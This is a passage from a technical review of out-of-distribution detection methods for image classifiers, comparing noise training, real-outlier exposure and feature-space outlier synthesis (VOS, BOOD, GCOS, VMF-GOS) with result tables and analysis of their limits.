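| CIFAR-10 photographs | 34.8 | 20.9 | 14.0 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 35.0 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
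| Classrooms | 32.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 34.0 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 67.8 |

Learning to detect noise helped the house-number classifier detect photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier also learned to reject noise and became much better at rejecting house numbers, but it accepted unfamiliar photographs about as often as before. A classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs showed the same pattern. Hein and colleagues observe that the task is harder when the two image sets have similar structure. A network can separate photographs from blurred noise just by detecting edges and textures that the noise lacks, and unfamiliar photographs have those too.

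The row for altered noise measures coverage. After training on random noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1 on fresh noise, which is ideal. Yet a 200-step search found a confidently classified image near almost every one of those noise images. Training on random noise had left these confident regions in place, and testing on more random noise did not reveal them. Adversarial training removed most of them but required 40 search steps per noise image.

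Another test multiplied all the pixel values of uniform static by a common factor until the classifier was 99.9 per cent confident, then clipped the result to the allowed range. For the house-number classifier trained on adversarial noise, the typical factor was about 50, at which clipping sets 98 per cent of an image's values to the maximum. The classifier was still more than 95 per cent confident on half of these nearly white images. The CIFAR-10 classifier was that confident on only 3.4 per cent of its clipped images. Neither kind of noise training noticeably harmed accuracy on familiar images, so noise is a useful precaution against meaningless inputs, though the classifier can still be confident on some of them.

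### Real photographs as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images as training outliers instead of synthetic ones. They fine-tuned a trained CIFAR-10 classifier for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 images and web photographs, after removing all CIFAR images from the latter. For the web photographs, a loss term favours equal predicted probabilities for all classes. They set the weight of this term using separate validation outliers, including uniform noise, so the test sets did not influence it.

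AUROC does not depend on which definition of FPR95 a paper uses, so it allows a rough comparison with noise training. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in both studies reached an AUROC of about 98 per cent on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 photographs, training on real outliers raised the AUROC from 88 to 93 per cent, while training on adversarial noise left it at 85. On indoor and other scenes from the LSUN collection, real outliers raised it from 89 to 98 per cent, and noise lowered it from 87 to 86. The studies used different networks and slightly different LSUN images, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

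Training on photographs also improved the detection of noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate on Gaussian noise, at 95 per cent recall, fell from 14.4 to 0.7 per cent. A classifier of 200 ImageNet classes improved less, from 73 to 45 per cent, although it had almost no false alarms on unfamiliar scenes. Realistic outliers can therefore leave distant regions uncovered, as boundary points did in the two-dimensional test by Vernekar and colleagues.

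Hendrycks and colleagues found synthetic outliers much less useful than real ones. When they added Gaussian noise to training images, the classifier soon learned to recognise the noise but did not get better at detecting other unfamiliar images. This counts against the simplest form of local sampling, but they did not report training on uniform draws, so it is not evidence against those. They also tested the generator of Lee and colleagues without tuning it to each test set. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average AUROC from 88.1 to 89.6 per cent, while fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 97.2 per cent.

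The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. The CIFAR-10 classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5 per cent with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1 per cent with 30 classes and 85.3 per cent with 50. Reducing the number of web photographs to 50,000 made almost no difference to detection.

A large web collection probably contains scenes like those in the tests, so the test images may not be truly unfamiliar. This overlap cannot explain every gain, because a house-number classifier trained against web photographs also became better at detecting emojis. Improvements were small where unfamiliar images most resembled familiar ones. For a CIFAR-100 classifier detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, the false-alarm rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.1 per cent. Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) add in *UQGAN* that suitable collections are not always available and cover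 only a small part of the real world.

### Gaussian tails in feature space

A network's last hidden layer describes each image with far fewer numbers than its pixels. In one common classifier for CIFAR images there are 128 features, compared with 3,072 pixel values. *VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, invents points in this feature space during training:

1. It stores recent feature vectors from each class $k$ and estimates their mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together.
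2. It draws new vectors $v$ from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
3. It keeps only the least likely draws, which have the largest squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2=(v-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)$. This measures distance in units of the data's spread in each direction.
4. It feeds these vectors into the last layer and trains the network to tell them from real ones.

To tell them apart, the method computes the energy

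$$E(v)=-\ln\sum_{k}e^{f_k(v)},$$

where $f_k(v)$ is the score of class $k$. The energy is low if any class has a high score. A small trainable function turns it into a probability that the vector is real, and the logistic loss penalises mistakes.

Sampling from the Gaussian gives good control over distance from the class mean. In 128 dimensions, $D^2$ has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, so a typical draw is about 11.3 units from the class mean. The least likely of 10,000 draws is about 14 units away, just outside the region of typical features. Uniform draws from a box that extends four units from the mean along each axis would be about 26 units away, so uniform sampling would fail in feature space too.

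Covering every direction remains impossible, because having a point within 60 degrees of every direction takes at least 170 million points per class, by the bound used earlier for noisy copies.

Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, reports that virtual outliers reduced the FPR95 of object detectors by up to 9.36 percentage points, from 56.9 per cent with the best earlier method to 47.5. The earlier method used the energy of a network trained without outliers. Results on classifiers vary. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, virtual outliers raised the AUROC for dog breeds from 88 to 99 per cent but lowered it for defects in industrial parts from 95 to 80.

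### Across a class boundary and back to pixels

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, convert their invented features into images, so that the whole network can train on them. They begin with an encoder whose image features match the text representations that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, accepts as input. Starting from the features $z$ of a training image with class $y$, they repeat the step

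$$z \leftarrow z+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z),y)\big)$$

with $\alpha=0.015$, which raises the classification loss $\ell$ until the predicted class changes. They select the 5 per cent of features that need the fewest steps, move them across the boundary and slightly beyond it, and let Stable Diffusion turn them into pictures. For CIFAR-100 they made 100,000 pictures.

The full method had an average FPR95 of 10.7 per cent and an AUROC of 97.4 on five unfamiliar image sets. When Liao and colleagues started from randomly chosen features, the FPR95 rose to 44.3 per cent and the AUROC fell to 89.8. When they selected features near a boundary but did not move them across it, the FPR95 was 99.6 per cent and the AUROC was 7.8, far worse than guessing. The detector had learned to reject pictures of familiar classes, an extreme case of the wrong labels that local sampling can produce.

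Taking two further steps after crossing the boundary worked best. More steps may carry a point into another familiar class, and a point between two classes may be ambiguous without being unfamiliar.

The whole procedure took about 16.7 hours, including 7.5 to generate the images. It also depends on outside data, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of images. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse on data unlike the generator's training data.

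### Low-variance directions

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) replaces random directions with those in which a class's features vary least. It uses principal component analysis, which ranks independent directions by variance, and excludes the leading directions that together explain 90 per cent of the variance. It then creates a point at $\mu\pm\alpha v$, where $\mu$ is the class mean and $v$ is one of the remaining directions or an average of several. It chooses $\alpha$ so that the point's squared Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out familiar images.

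Such a point is more unusual than its overall distance suggests. If the features were Gaussian in 128 dimensions, these percentiles would be about 155 and 168. A real feature vector reaches that total through moderate deviations in many directions, but the invented one lies about 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction. The actual displacement may still be small, because the features vary so little in that direction.

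The paper tests four datasets where the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. In the coloured digits dataset, for example, each digit has a fixed colour in training and a different one in testing. The table shows the AUROC in per cent.

| Dataset | No outliers | Gaussian tails | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
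| Dog breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Industrial parts | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Retinal scans | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |

The five-run means are more trustworthy than the main results, and on coloured digits and dog breeds they fall below the figures for Gaussian tails. They average 91.4 per cent over the four datasets, compared with 93.5 for the main results and 92.0 for NCIS, a method that generates outliers with a diffusion model.

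These comparisons change the loss as well as the outliers. With the same loss for both kinds of outlier, those from Gaussian tails gave an average AUROC of 90.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, and those from low-variance directions gave 88.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, both gave 80.8 per cent. On 100 ImageNet classes, the complete methods scored 94.3 per cent for GCOS and 94.1 per cent for Gaussian tails. Placing the outliers more carefully therefore gave no consistent advantage over Gaussian tails.

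### A ring on the sphere

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, study classifiers whose training classes differ greatly in size, up to a ratio of 100 to 1. They rescale each feature vector to length one, which places it on a sphere. They describe a class by its mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\mu^\top z}$. If $t=\mu^\top z$ is the cosine between a feature vector and the class mean, then for large $\kappa$

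$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $d-1$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$.

The method draws $\xi$ uniformly between two and three standard deviations above the mean, converts it back to a cosine, and combines $\mu$ with a random perpendicular unit vector $v_\perp$:

$$z=t\mu+\sqrt{1-t^2}\,v_\perp .$$

With 128 features and $\kappa=500$, for example, a typical familiar vector is about 29 degrees from its class mean, and the outliers are spread uniformly at random around a ring between about 33 and 34 degrees from that mean.

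On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the new method had an average AUROC of 91.7 per cent over six tests, compared with 92.9 for EAT, a method that trains on real outlier images. On unbalanced CIFAR-100, the new method averaged 77.1 per cent and EAT 75.5. That lead comes from the house numbers test set, where the new method scored 98.4 per cent and EAT 83.1. Without that set, the new method averages 72.8 per cent and EAT 73.9.

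The gain also depended on how Peng and colleagues scored the test images. With the energy score on unbalanced CIFAR-100, their full method had an AUROC of 70.3 per cent, slightly below the 71.5 of a network trained without it. The method reached 77.1 only with ODIN, which slightly alters each test image before scoring it. ODIN did not help the ordinary network. Their ablation adds the virtual outliers together with a new contrastive loss, so it does not isolate the ring's contribution.

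### What feature space leaves open

Methods that use variances must estimate them, and small variances are the hardest to estimate accurately. If all 128 features had the same true variance, the smallest estimated variance would be about 41 per cent of the true value with 1,000 independent feature vectors, and about 0.2 per cent with 139, the average number of training images per breed in the dog dataset. The features can then seem to barely vary along some direction purely by chance. The class clusters also vary in shape, as *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* observes, so a single Gaussian may fit some of them badly.

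The energy score adds another limitation. The last layer is linear, so with ten classes and 128 features, a vector can move in at least 118 independent directions without changing any class score. The energy doesn't change in these directions either, however many outliers the method draws there. Along any other line through the class mean, the energy is a concave function of position. The average energy of two opposite points, $\mu+u$ and $\mu-u$, can therefore only fall or stay level as they move outwards, but detection requires it to rise. The extra trainable function in virtual outlier synthesis can partly compensate during training, but the usual test uses the energy itself, so any improvement at such symmetric outliers has to come from changes to the features.

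Unfamiliar images can also have familiar features. Each image has 3,072 pixel values but only 128 features, so there are at least 2,944 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels leaves every feature the same, to a first approximation. Most of these changes are harmless, but the network can also discard important differences. If a classifier of coloured digits relied on colour alone, a three in the colour normally used for sevens would have the same features as an ordinary seven, and no outlier drawn in feature space could separate the two.

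Oberdiek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by generating points in the compressed space of an autoencoder and training the classifier on the decoded images. They surround each class separately, and in low-dimensional spaces they add a loss term that spreads the points more evenly in all directions. But they note that the autoencoder removes adversarial directions, so their classifier is not trained against deliberately altered images.

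### Detectors without OOD points

A detector can also measure how unusual a feature vector is without training on any OOD points. ViM, for example, combines the class scores with the size of the feature vector's component outside the main directions of variation. It measures all the low-variance directions at once, whereas GCOS samples them. Liao and colleagues compare several such detectors with methods that train on invented points, averaging over five unfamiliar image sets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100. All figures are in per cent.

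| Detector | Invented points | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | None | 80.2 | 76.5 | 48.1 | 90.0 |
| Distance to nearby training features | None | 74.3 | 79.5 | 41.4 | 91.2 |
| ReAct, which caps large activations | None | 77.5 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 91.6 |
| ViM | None | 68.0 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 86.6 |
| Generator of Lee and colleagues | Images | 87.4 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 67.0 |
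| Virtual outlier synthesis | Features | 74.0 | 79.5 | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| DreamOOD, images from unlikely features | Images | 40.3 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 92.0 |
| BOOD | Images | 10.7 | 97.4 | 35.4 | 92.4 |

Virtual outlier synthesis gained little over detectors that use no OOD points. ViM beat it on CIFAR-100, and both ReAct and the distance to nearby features beat it on ImageNet-100. BOOD was clearly ahead on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-100 its AUROC was less than one point above that of ReAct, which needs no generated images or extra training. The comparison does not include training on real outliers.

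The 2026 results for GCOS are also mixed. On CIFAR-10, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* reports a higher AUROC on both textures and scenes for GCOS than for two detectors that use no OOD points. But on CIFAR-100 textures, ASH, which adjusts a trained network's activations at test time, scored 83.6 per cent, compared with 76.8 for GCOS and 74.5 for Gaussian tails.

The same paper reports much larger advantages on its four datasets of similar images, but these are hard to trust. On dog breeds, a detector that uses the highest class score had an AUROC of 58 per cent, while one that uses the energy of a network trained without outliers had 88 per cent. With ten classes, the highest score and the negative of the energy differ by at most 2.3, so on the same network they should usually rank images in nearly the same order. The two results therefore probably come from different networks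 or test conditions.

Training images can also supply outliers. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find patches of a photograph where a trained network detects almost no sign of the labelled object, such as the branches behind a bird, and fine-tune the network to respond weakly to them. The method needs no sampling distribution or outside images, and it can improve detectors such as ReAct. It assumes that out-of-distribution photographs share backgrounds with the training photographs, which is plausible for birds and butterflies but less so for a new defect on a familiar machine part.
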